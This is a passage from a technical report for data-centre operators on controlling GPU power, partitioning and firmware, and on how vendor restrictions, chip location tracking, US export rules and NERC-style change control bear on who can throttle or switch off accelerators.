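Meta's engineers have described how a large operator chooses the number. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, cover a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs, each of which can draw up to 1,200 W. The site has a fixed power supply, so a lower cap leaves room for more GPUs. Meta maximised

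T(p) = N(p) × f(p),

where p is the cap, N(p) is the number of GPUs that fit in the power budget, f(p) is the performance of one GPU, and T(p) is the total. With a very high cap, the last watts add little performance. With a very low cap, the site spends too much of its power on the network and other equipment that each GPU needs regardless of its speed. The best cap was 80% of the maximum.

The optimum was not lower because of memory speed, which stayed constant as the engineers reduced the cap from 1,200 to 1,000 W but had dropped by 15% at 800 W. Meta had to make its first estimate 6 to 12 months before the GPUs were available, using limited data from the vendor. Meta reports that its approach led the industry to offer products with different power limits. Smaller operators usually have to accept the range a vendor offers, but a customer of Meta's size can apparently influence it.

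In large training jobs, thousands of GPUs work in step and the slowest one delays the rest. When a power panel or switchboard approaches its limit, Meta therefore lowers the cap on every accelerator connected to it. GPUs with equal caps can still run at different speeds. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports notable differences between individual H100 and H200 GPUs under the same caps, while the results for any one GPU varied by less than 5%. An operator should therefore try a new cap on several GPUs before applying it to all of them.

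A GPU can also draw more power than its cap. In *Towards Improved Power Management in Cloud GPUs*, Patel, Gong and colleagues ran 38 workloads on an A100 and two workstation GPUs, all older than Hopper. Some workloads briefly exceeded the cap by up to 38%, and one did so repeatedly by up to 15%. A memory-heavy program drew 120 W under a 100 W cap for a long period, because the GPU slowed its processing cores but hardly slowed its memory. The program kept to the cap once the researchers lowered the memory clock. These figures may not apply to newer chips, but the operator needs spare electrical capacity above the sum of its caps unless it has measured the peaks with its own meters.

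Clock limits control speed directly and power only indirectly. An administrator can fix the GPU clock or limit it to a range, and the GPU uses the nearest speed it supports. It may still run slower if it reaches a power or temperature limit. On Hopper, a new memory clock takes effect only after the driver reloads. Starting with Rubin, the operator can also shift the curve that links voltage and frequency, but only towards lower frequencies and within a range that NVIDIA sets.

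### Workload profiles and their priorities

Setting each control separately takes expertise, because a change to one can alter the effect of another. With Blackwell, NVIDIA introduced workload power profiles, which change several controls together. NVIDIA designed the Max-Q profiles for energy efficiency and the Max-P profiles for speed. The first release had a version of each for training and for inference (running trained models). NVIDIA's engineers chose the values in each profile, including its power limit, maximum frequency and memory clock.

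Users can request several profiles at once. NVIDIA's driver then resolves conflicts between them as follows:

1. If NVIDIA has marked two profiles as incompatible, the driver applies the one with the higher priority and ignores the other completely.
2. If two profiles are compatible but give different values for the same control, the driver uses the value from the profile with the higher priority.
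3. The driver combines all the remaining settings.

An operator might request one profile for computation and another for memory-heavy work. If they are incompatible, only one takes effect. With a compatible pair, such as the computation profile and Max-P, the GPU gets a mixture of the two. In nvidia-smi, a lower number means a higher priority. The tool lists requested and enforced profiles separately, and an operator should check the enforced list, since a successful request does not mean the profile is active.

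Each profile has its own priority. Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe no rule that ranks an operator's request above a tenant's, so a tenant's Max-P profile might override the operator's Max-Q profile if NVIDIA gave it a higher priority. All requests also go through the kernel driver, which the tenant installs under passthrough. An operator that relies on profiles to reduce power in an emergency should first test them on a GPU whose driver is controlled by a tenant.

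Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested the profiles mostly on servers with eight 1,000 W B200 GPUs, usually 8 to 12 servers at a time. They compared each run with the default settings and measured the power of all system components. For the individual applications in the table, they limited performance loss to 3%.

| Test on B200 | Performance loss | Data centre power saved |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Q, DeepSeek R1 language model | 3% | 12% |
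| Max-Q, Llama 3.1 70B language model | 2% | 9% |
| Max-Q, GROMACS molecular simulation | 1% | 15% |
| Training profiles, average | 1% | 5% |
| Inference profiles, average | 3% | 8% |
| Lower GPU clock only, average | 10% | 5% |

The strongest argument for profiles is how they compare with lowering the clock. Lowering the clock slows the cores that do the arithmetic, whereas a profile can save power in parts of the GPU that the job barely uses. On H100s, with no limit on performance loss, Max-Q reduced power by 18% to 36% and performance by 3% to 16%.

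The paper also reports a throughput increase of up to 13% for a data centre with limited power, assuming the operator uses the saved power to run more GPUs. Max-P improved performance by 2% to 3% in the main results, but the conclusion gives a figure of up to 10% without explaining the difference. NVIDIA built the feature, chose the applications and ran the tests, so operators should repeat the comparison with their own jobs.

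### Power smoothing on Blackwell

Training creates another problem when thousands of GPUs start or stop together. According to NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals*, the resulting swings in power demand have caused failures in transformers, backup power systems and the utility's equipment. Power stations need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. Power smoothing limits how fast a GPU's power can rise at the start of a job. When the work stops, it uses a circuit called a power burner to keep drawing electricity and then taper off, which wastes energy.

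NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, a reference page for programmers, lists up to five preset profiles with eight parameters each. These presets are separate from the Max-Q and Max-P profiles.

| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Power floor | Minimum power, as a percentage of the module's ceiling |
| Ramp-up rate | How fast power may rise |
| Ramp-down rate | How fast power may fall |
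| Ramp-down hysteresis | Delay before power starts to ramp down, in milliseconds |
| Secondary power floor | A separate minimum while the GPU is working, in watts |
| Activation window | Period over which the GPU averages its power to decide when to switch from the secondary floor to the main one |
| Target window | Period over which the GPU averages its power to calculate the main floor; zero means that it uses the percentage instead |
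| Activation offset | Margin above the secondary floor at which the switch happens, in watts |

The reference page and a newer copy of it wrongly call the first parameter "Percent temperature floor". The parameter sets a floor on power, as a percentage of the maximum. Its name in the code contains the letters TMP, which stand for Total Module Power according to the nvidia-smi manual. In the manual's example, a 50% floor with a 1,000 W maximum gives a minimum of 500 W. An operator who trusted the label might raise the floor to keep the chips warm and increase power use by mistake.

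Changing the presets or turning smoothing on or off requires administrator rights (root on Linux). A user with sufficient permissions can also set an administrator override, which replaces the value in the active preset. The manual lists nvidia-smi commands for changing the first four parameters but none for changing the others or setting an override, so operators probably have to set overrides out-of-band. It mentions privilege levels from 0 to 2 without explaining who assigns them. Under passthrough the tenant has root in its own virtual machine, so the operator should ask NVIDIA whether root there is enough to turn smoothing off.

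NVIDIA keeps some control even over the parameters it exposes. The driver raises the switching point between the two floors if the operator sets it below a fixed minimum. Smoothing wears out the circuit that performs it, and nvidia-smi reports the percentage of the circuit's life remaining. An operator that plans to use smoothing every day should record this figure regularly and ask what happens when it reaches zero and whether the warranty covers it.

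### A worked example of one power ramp

Suppose a training job stops on 10,000 GPUs, and each GPU's power falls from 1,200 W to 200 W with a ramp-down rate of 100 W/s and no delay. The fall takes 10 seconds. During that time, each GPU draws an average of 500 W more than it would after an instant drop, so it uses an extra 500 W × 10 s = 5 kJ. Across all the GPUs, that is 50 MJ, or about 14 kWh, for each event. In return, the site's demand falls by 1 MW per second instead of dropping by 10 MW at once.

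| Assumed figure | Who chose it |
|---|---|
| 1,200 W at the start | NVIDIA set the maximum cap; the operator left it there; the tenant's job used all of it |
| 200 W at the end | Nobody directly; it depends on the chip, its firmware and any software still loaded |
| 100 W/s | Whoever had the rights to set the preset or the override |
| No delay | Whoever set the hysteresis to zero |
| 10,000 GPUs stopping together | The tenant's job and the operator's scheduling |

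An example GPU in NVIDIA's Redfish documentation has a power cap range with the same two endpoints. But the lower number is only the smallest cap the GPU accepts, and the GPU was drawing 159 W in that example. An operator should measure the idle power of its own GPUs before using this calculation.

The waste is small if such stops are rare. With one every hour, the 10,000 GPUs would lose about 330 kWh a day, or roughly 0.1% of what they would use at full power. Each second that a GPU holds 1,200 W before ramping down wastes another 1 kJ.

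A mistake with units could waste far more energy. The nvidia-smi manual gives ramp rates in milliwatts per second, but NVIDIA's programming reference gives them in watts per second. Both may be right if nvidia-smi converts the value. But if someone entered 100, meaning watts per second, and the GPU read it as milliwatts per second, power would take nearly three hours to fall and the site would waste about 14 MWh, unless the driver rejected such a low rate. An operator should time one ramp on a single test GPU before setting the rate anywhere else.

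NVIDIA has published measurements of power smoothing by capacitors in a rack's power supplies. It measured a power shelf in a GB200 rack while training a language model, first with the old power supplies and then with new ones containing the capacitors. The new supplies cut peak demand from the grid by 30%, but this result does not show how well the firmware's ramps and floors work. The capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU, enough to cover a 1,000 W gap for only 0.065 seconds. They can even out rapid swings during training, but a 10-second ramp still depends on the burner and the firmware.

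*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, tests methods of smoothing power draw on real hardware and in Microsoft's power simulator. According to NVIDIA's summary, the paper used adjustable ramp rates, power floors and stop delays on GB200s, and the results support coordination between GPUs, racks and the grid. Operators can also smooth power draw in their own software. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a system that tracks GPU activity within milliseconds. An operator can read and change such software, but has to maintain it and keep it working with every training job.

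### In-band and out-of-band control

The operator can access most of these settings in-band, through the operating system and driver, or out-of-band, through Redfish, an industry standard for managing servers over a network.

| | In-band | Out-of-band |
|---|---|---|
| Main tools | nvidia-smi and NVIDIA's cluster software | Redfish |
| Who has access | The system's administrator, which under passthrough is the tenant | Whoever has a BMC account, normally the operator |
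| Power cap on DGX H100 | For each GPU | A GPU limit within the server's power budget, such as 5,600 W |
| Power cap on DGX B200 | For each GPU | For each GPU |
| Workload profiles on B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Power smoothing on GB300 | Yes | Yes |

Out-of-band control suits an operator that has to reduce power across a whole site, for example when the utility asks it to. NVIDIA's *Optimize Data Center Efficiency for AI and HPC Workloads with Power Profiles* recommends Redfish for this purpose and expects ordinary users to choose profiles through their job scheduler. Redfish control also depends on the BMC's firmware, because NVIDIA's power management software requires a minimum BMC firmware version for each type of server.

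NVIDIA's documentation does not fully specify which setting applies when the two routes conflict. For power caps on a module, the enforced limit is the lowest of several limits, including the cap software requested. If the Redfish cap is also one of those limits, the lower cap takes precedence regardless of route, and a tenant could not raise the operator's limit. But if both routes write to the same setting, the most recent command would apply. For workload profiles, the profile's priority determines which setting applies, and for smoothing, an administrator override takes precedence over the preset.

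An operator can find out in a few minutes which power cap applies when Redfish and nvidia-smi set different ones. On a test GPU that accepts both values, it sets 700 W through Redfish and 900 W through nvidia-smi, then reads the enforced limit. It then reverses the order, swaps the values and reloads the driver. The GPU should run at full load during each step, and an external power meter gives better evidence than the GPU's own reading, which may be inaccurate. A firmware update could change which cap applies, so the operator should repeat the test after every update.

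### What cloud providers found missing

Patel and colleagues, including researchers at Microsoft, examined these controls from a cloud provider's perspective. Their main complaint was that passthrough removed the provider's in-band control at a time when there was no standard out-of-band alternative. NVIDIA had a proprietary out-of-band method that could set power caps, but it offered few measurements and commands. Without a dependable fallback, providers had to reserve power they could otherwise have used for more servers.

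The researchers also found throttling that the documentation did not explain. One of the workstation GPUs, an RTX A5000, ran its memory 5% below the maximum speed even when they had set the clock explicitly and the GPU had reached no power or temperature limit. They learned the reason only because NVIDIA answered them, saying that the lower speed kept performance stable in memory-heavy work. However, the throttling occurred in every workload they tested.

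Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Operators of Blackwell servers can cap each GPU's power through Redfish and use workload profiles to choose between speed and efficiency, as the researchers had asked. Other gaps may remain. The researchers wanted a fixed time limit on power spikes above the cap, but the nvidia-smi manual gives none. They also found that customers sharing one GPU could not have separate power limits, and that an A100 stayed at its highest clock speed while an idle program was loaded. Uptime Institute's *GPU power management is a work in progress* (2025) still listed high idle power as a problem with GPU servers.

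### The Open Compute management interface

A large operator may buy accelerators from several vendors and does not want to write new control software for each. The Open Compute Project, through which technology companies share hardware designs, has published a common interface for managing them. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, describes version 0.5. Four of the six authors worked at NVIDIA, one at Microsoft and one at Google.

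For a single accelerator card, the interface requires a power cap on the whole card, while separate caps for each chip are optional. The whole-card cap is required only "if supported by the hardware design", so a vendor could leave it out and still comply. A board with several GPUs must have its own management controller that accepts Redfish commands. The interface also calls for reliable power and temperature readings every second, which is frequent enough for routine monitoring but would miss the short spikes that Patel and colleagues measured.

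NVIDIA's recent servers follow the general design in letting operators set power caps on GPU boards through Redfish. But the commands for workload profiles are in a section of Redfish reserved for each manufacturer's own additions, so software written for NVIDIA's profiles would not work on another vendor's accelerators, even if both accepted the same power cap command.

An operator cannot tell which controls work from a vendor's general claim to support Redfish or the Open Compute interface. Before buying, the operator should ask which version of the interface the vendor supports and which optional parts it has implemented. The operator can then try to set a power cap on a sample machine using only the standard commands, not the vendor's software, and check that the power falls.

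## Establish who can restrict, reassign or switch off computing capacity

Power caps and clock limits affect how fast an accelerator works, while other decisions determine who may use it, for what work, and whether it runs at all. An operator that knows who made such a decision knows whom to ask to change it.

| Decision | Who holds it | Where it takes effect | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
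| How tenants share capacity | Operator | Virtual machines, partitions, job scheduler | Change it |
| Which work runs next inside the chip | Vendor, through firmware; the operator may choose a policy | Scheduling firmware and hardware | Choose a policy and measure the result |
| Restrictions built into a product | Vendor | Chip, VBIOS, driver, licensing software | Test before buying and after updates |
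| Restrictions required by law | Government | Export licences, conditions of sale, possibly software in the chip | Comply and keep records |

Suppose a tenant's job suddenly runs at half speed on a GPU that has reached no power or temperature limit. The operator may have put a second tenant on the GPU, a licence may have expired, or an update may have added a restriction. The operator can check the first two causes in its own records, but to check the third it usually has to run a test with the version from before the update.

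### Partitioning and on-chip scheduling

The operator is the party most clearly able to switch off a tenant's capacity. It decides which tenant gets which server, and it can stop a virtual machine and give the GPU to someone else, or cut the server's power through the BMC. Amazon sells its Spot machines at a discount because it can take them back with two minutes' notice.

Many jobs are too small for a whole GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100, divides one GPU into as many as seven instances. Each has its own cores and its own share of memory and cache, so a heavy job in one instance has little effect on the others. An administrator turns MIG on and picks instance sizes from a list that NVIDIA fixes. The A100 has 108 blocks of cores, and each of the seven smallest instances gets 14, which leaves 10 blocks, or about 9%, idle. The instances disappear when the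 server restarts, so the operator has to recreate them and check the result. AMD's MI300X can similarly appear as one device or eight.

Programs can also share the same cores by taking turns. On NVIDIA GPUs, the closed resource manager on the GSP sets up queues of work, and the chip switches between them. With NVIDIA's vGPU software, the operator can at least choose one of three scheduling policies. Suppose a GPU has room for four equal virtual GPUs, two are running, and only one of them has work.

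| Policy | Share of GPU time for the busy virtual GPU |
|---|---|
| Best effort | Up to 100%, because it can use the other's idle time |
| Equal share | 50%, because two virtual GPUs are running |
| Fixed share | 25%, because the GPU has room for four |

Best effort wastes the least capacity but guarantees nothing when both tenants are busy. Fixed share gives each tenant the same speed every day, which makes it easier to sell. The operator can also set each turn to last between 1 and 30 milliseconds. To check that the firmware follows the chosen policy, the operator can run a known job in one virtual GPU, start a heavy job in another, and compare the speeds with the table.

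### Licensed features and product limits

Each virtual machine that uses NVIDIA's vGPU software must obtain a licence from a licence server. Without one, a virtual GPU works normally for about 20 minutes. The software then slows the GPU's graphics and restricts its resources, which can stop some programs from working. The operator can run the licence server on its own site so that losing the connection to NVIDIA does not immediately reduce its capacity. The operator should also record when the licences expire.

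Vendors set other limits as part of the product, as Tenstorrent did with a firmware update that cut the number of cores on cards customers already owned. Some of these limits exist because of the law. After the US restricted exports of the A100 in 2022, NVIDIA sold Chinese customers the A800, whose links to other GPUs carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. NVIDIA said at the time that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. A restriction that a new driver could lift is unlikely to have satisfied the US government, and a driver had lifted a restriction on NVIDIA's gaming cards a year earlier.

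### The mining limiter of 2021

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming GPUs that gamers struggled to find any. In February, NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. On the same day, it announced a separate range of products for miners. The limiter served gamers and also helped NVIDIA sell separate products to gamers and miners.

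NVIDIA said that the driver, the VBIOS and the chip enforced the limit together, checking one another in what it called a secure handshake. The card would therefore not work normally if its owner altered the driver or VBIOS.

In March, NVIDIA itself released a test driver, version 470.05, that removed the limit in some configurations. The company said the driver contained code meant for internal development. The handshake succeeded because NVIDIA had signed the driver. NVIDIA withdrew the file, but owners had already copied it and did not have to install a newer version. From May, NVIDIA shipped RTX 3060 cards that needed a later driver with an updated limiter. It also added limiters to new batches of other models.

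Developers of mining software then found ways to recover part of the lost speed, and later all of it. In 2022, a criminal group that had broken into NVIDIA's network demanded that the company remove the limiter. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and a month later users reported that a new driver had lifted the limit.

Signatures kept owners from changing the policy but did not protect against NVIDIA's own mistake. The limiter also shows that a vendor can program a GPU to detect and slow a particular type of work. NVIDIA announced this restriction before the cards went on sale, but a vendor could also add one to an accelerator in a later update. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has done this to its data-centre GPUs. An operator can check for such a limit by timing a few of its most important jobs before and after each update, since a general speed test might not trigger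 a limit aimed at one kind of work.

### China's questions about the H20

Unlike the mining limiter, which slowed down one kind of work, a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. In 2025 the Chinese government asked NVIDIA whether it had built one into the H20, a slower accelerator that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export limits. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company after the US lifted restrictions on the H20, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. The agency accused NVIDIA of building kill switches and extensive tracking into its accelerators, heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reported. Nobody has published technical evidence of either in the H20.

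NVIDIA's chief security officer, Reber, answered in a blog post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was also addressing US policymakers, some of whom wanted such controls. The post called them a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

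Reber's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Its designers meant only the authorities to use that access, but critics warned that others would exploit it. Reber also distinguished such hardware from optional software, such as a feature that finds or wipes a lost phone. A user can turn the software off and its maker can repair a flaw in it, as PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarised the argument, but neither is possible with a switch built permanently into a chip.

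The argument is strong against hardware switches but applies less to signed firmware. NVIDIA can already use a signed update to reduce what a GPU can do. This is not a kill switch, because the operator, or a tenant with its own driver, has to install the update first. An operator that controls its own updates can therefore refuse the restriction, which it could not do with a remote switch.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested that regulators might one day lock or throttle chips in forbidden places. The checks it proposed, however, would only report a chip's location. Disabling a smuggled chip would do more than reporting it, because the smuggler's customer would be left with useless hardware. But an attacker who stole the key used to disable chips could also disable GPUs in lawful data centres, perhaps thousands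 at once, and the operators could do little until the vendor repaired the system.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have focused on the location of chips. In May 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By 9 December 2026, the House had added it to the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The defence bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

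A draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), shows how the system might work. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export. The draft permits several kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips
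- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server
- other methods that the department finds reliable enough

According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version of the bill that the committee passed in 2026 keeps the one-year deadline and still treats inspections as one option among several. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

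The draft Act says that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing changes what a chip does depending on where it is.) This is narrower than the ban on kill switches that supporters often describe. The clause would not stop a vendor from adding a kill switch voluntarily, and it does not limit the government's powers under other laws. The drafters also appear to have deleted a passage directing the department to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work.

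The draft could also affect how operators protect their networks. Companies with an export licence would have to report credible information that someone had tampered with a chip, including attempts to disable its location check. An operator that blocks a vendor's connections for security reasons might look like a smuggler. It should agree on the block with its supplier beforehand and record the reasons.

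### How location checks work, and the case for and against them

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the landmark measures the total time. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. The greatest possible distance is therefore

d = 300 × t / 2,

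where t is the time in milliseconds and d is in kilometres. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer in 5 ms, the chip is at most 750 km away. China is more than twice as far, so the chip cannot be there.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because a busy network delays a signal just as distance does. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from the landmark but not nearer, unless they copy the chip's key or find another way to fake the reply. GPS is less suitable because its signals do not reach into data centres and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

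The case for the checks begins with the scale of smuggling. C4ADS (2026) found that restricted NVIDIA chips still reach China through universities and through companies in Southeast Asia. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled in 2024. The group argues that reliable checks could let the US export more chips to friendly countries. It also says a check would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles and would reveal nothing about the work the chip was doing.

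The cost of location verification looks modest. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The chips already have the necessary hardware, so NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA put nothing in writing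 and did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

Opponents have a better argument about trust. Foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company, however harmless the software, and might turn to Chinese suppliers. Beijing has also denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

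*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that timed checks are feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and would give investigators useful leads. It also warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention, and it recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest when it polices them. Operators also have a reason to prefer a third party, because it would keep information about their sites away from a supplier with which they negotiate prices.

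### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has a tool that can report where its GPUs are. It announced the tool in December 2025 and made it generally available in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA described it as an optional service that customers install themselves to keep large numbers of GPUs healthy. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the company confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

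The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent collects data about the server, its GPUs, the links between them, and the network, including power use, temperature, activity, errors and configuration, and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent is read-only, so it cannot change the server's settings, and NVIDIA publishes its source code. An operator can read the code or save a sample of the output to see what data the agent sends, but not what NVIDIA does with it afterwards. NVIDIA says it will use anonymous fault data from all its customers to predict failures.

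Power and activity records can be commercially sensitive even though they contain none of a tenant's files. They might show when a tenant started a large training job and how many GPUs it used. An operator should check whether its contracts with tenants allow it to share these records.

Fleet Intelligence monitors GPUs from the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it offers attestation only for the last two. NVIDIA's service checks those attestations daily or on demand. A Hopper GPU such as the H100 can therefore appear in the inventory without attestation. This limitation seems to come from the service rather than the chip, because researchers have demonstrated a timed location check on H100s that relied on the GPU's ability to prove its identity.

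The system estimates location from server data and the delay in the server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA has not published an accuracy figure. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that timed checks in general are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. By the formula above, that accuracy requires knowing the delay to within about 0.2 ms. Such a check can distinguish Malaysia from China, but often not two data centres in the same city.

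Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but in early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join it to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the US to use the tool. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export rules. At the time of the announcement, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

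Reber had defended optional software partly because users could turn it off. The agent is still read-only software, but a neocloud outside the US can no longer simply decline it. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which GPUs it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. An affected operator should get those answers in writing before it buys more GPUs. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with customers in Malaysia said it would adopt the tool if this helped those customers get approval for GPUs, though it worried about another layer of compliance.

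### The remote-access rule of November 2026

NVIDIA's announcement came 11 days after a new Commerce Department rule took effect. Export controls had mostly concerned where chips went, so a Chinese company could rent GPUs in a third country instead of importing them. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim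 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. For B200s, which have about 36,000 units each, it is around 330. Data centres that work together as a single system count together, so an operator cannot always stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's computing capacity across several sites.

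The rule also covers GPUs that an operator already has. If a data centre begins to serve restricted customers above the threshold, it can need a licence even though the original purchase was lawful. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline could face export restrictions. The operator therefore has to decide whom it may serve within limits set by the government.

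Location data helps little with that decision. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Fleet Intelligence addresses the first, while the remote-access rule mostly concerns the second. A GPU in an approved building in Singapore can pass every location check and still be used by a customer that needs a licence. To comply, the operator needs a list of tenants with their parent companies and a record of how much capacity each tenant uses. It already has much of this information because it assigns the GPUs.

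### Reporting, refusal of service and remote shutdown

Tracking and kill switches carry very different risks for an operator, and the evidence for them differs too, though public debate often treats them as one subject.

| Type of control | What it requires | Evidence for NVIDIA's accelerators in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Software on the server and a connection to NVIDIA | Strong: NVIDIA describes the system and says it covers over 100,000 GPUs |
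| Refusal of service | A decision by NVIDIA or a government to withhold sales, partner status or licences | Strong: export rules already do this, and NVIDIA reportedly ties partner status to Fleet Intelligence |
| Restriction by installed software | A driver, firmware version or licence check that limits the chip | Strong for vGPU licences; the mining limiter did it on gaming cards |
| Remote shutdown by the vendor | A way to send the chip a command, and firmware that obeys it | None in public; NVIDIA denies that it exists |

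If NVIDIA or the government refuses service, the operator's existing GPUs keep running. The operator may lose access to new chips, repairs or security fixes, but it has time to negotiate or find another supplier, whereas a remote shutdown would take effect at once. Location reports can give NVIDIA or the government a reason to refuse service later, but the reports cannot switch off GPUs.

The lack of evidence for a remote shutdown command is reassuring but not conclusive, because outsiders cannot read the firmware that would contain it. NVIDIA has publicly denied that such a command exists and would have a lot to lose if someone found one. A GPU has no direct connection to the internet, so a command would have to come through the server, its BMC or the data-centre network. The operator can monitor all of these and, if necessary, disconnect them from outside networks.

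## Keep a firmware baseline and approve every change

An operator has to know what firmware its machines ran before to notice an unwanted restriction, and it has to control its own updates to refuse one. Power companies, factories and telephone companies therefore keep a baseline for their closed equipment and require approval for any change from it. Most of their rules also apply to a GPU cluster, although one GPU server contains dozens of pieces of firmware, some of which have to change together.

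### What the North American grid standard requires

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's power grid. *CIP-010-4*, the version of its change control standard now in force, covers computer systems that could have a medium or high impact on the grid. The table lists its main requirements alongside a version for GPU clusters.

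| Requirement in CIP-010-4 | Version for a GPU cluster |
|---|---|
| Keep a baseline of the operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches | Add every firmware version, and every setting that affects power, speed or sharing |
| Authorise and document each change to the baseline, and update the baseline within 30 days | One person approves and another installs; a script updates the record the same day |
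| Before a change, work out which security controls it could affect, and check them afterwards | Check power caps, clock limits and job speed as well |
| On high-impact systems, test first and record how the test differs from normal operation | Test on spare servers, and note that eight GPUs cannot reproduce a 10,000-GPU job |
| Verify the source of the software and that nobody has altered it, where the source offers a way to do so | Check the vendor's signature or published fingerprint before installing |
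| On high-impact systems, look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days | Compare versions daily, and whenever a server returns from a repair or a tenant |

Any operator can copy the standard, and a later section covers whether data centres are legally required to follow it. Operators should not copy its definition of a baseline word for word, however. NERC asks for the operating system, "or firmware where no independent operating system exists". That wording suits a simple grid controller with a single firmware image, but read literally, it would let the operator of a GPU server record the Linux version and leave out the firmware in the GPUs and the BMC.

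The source check shows only that a file is genuine, and this NERC requirement does not cover the vendor's conduct or purchase contract terms.

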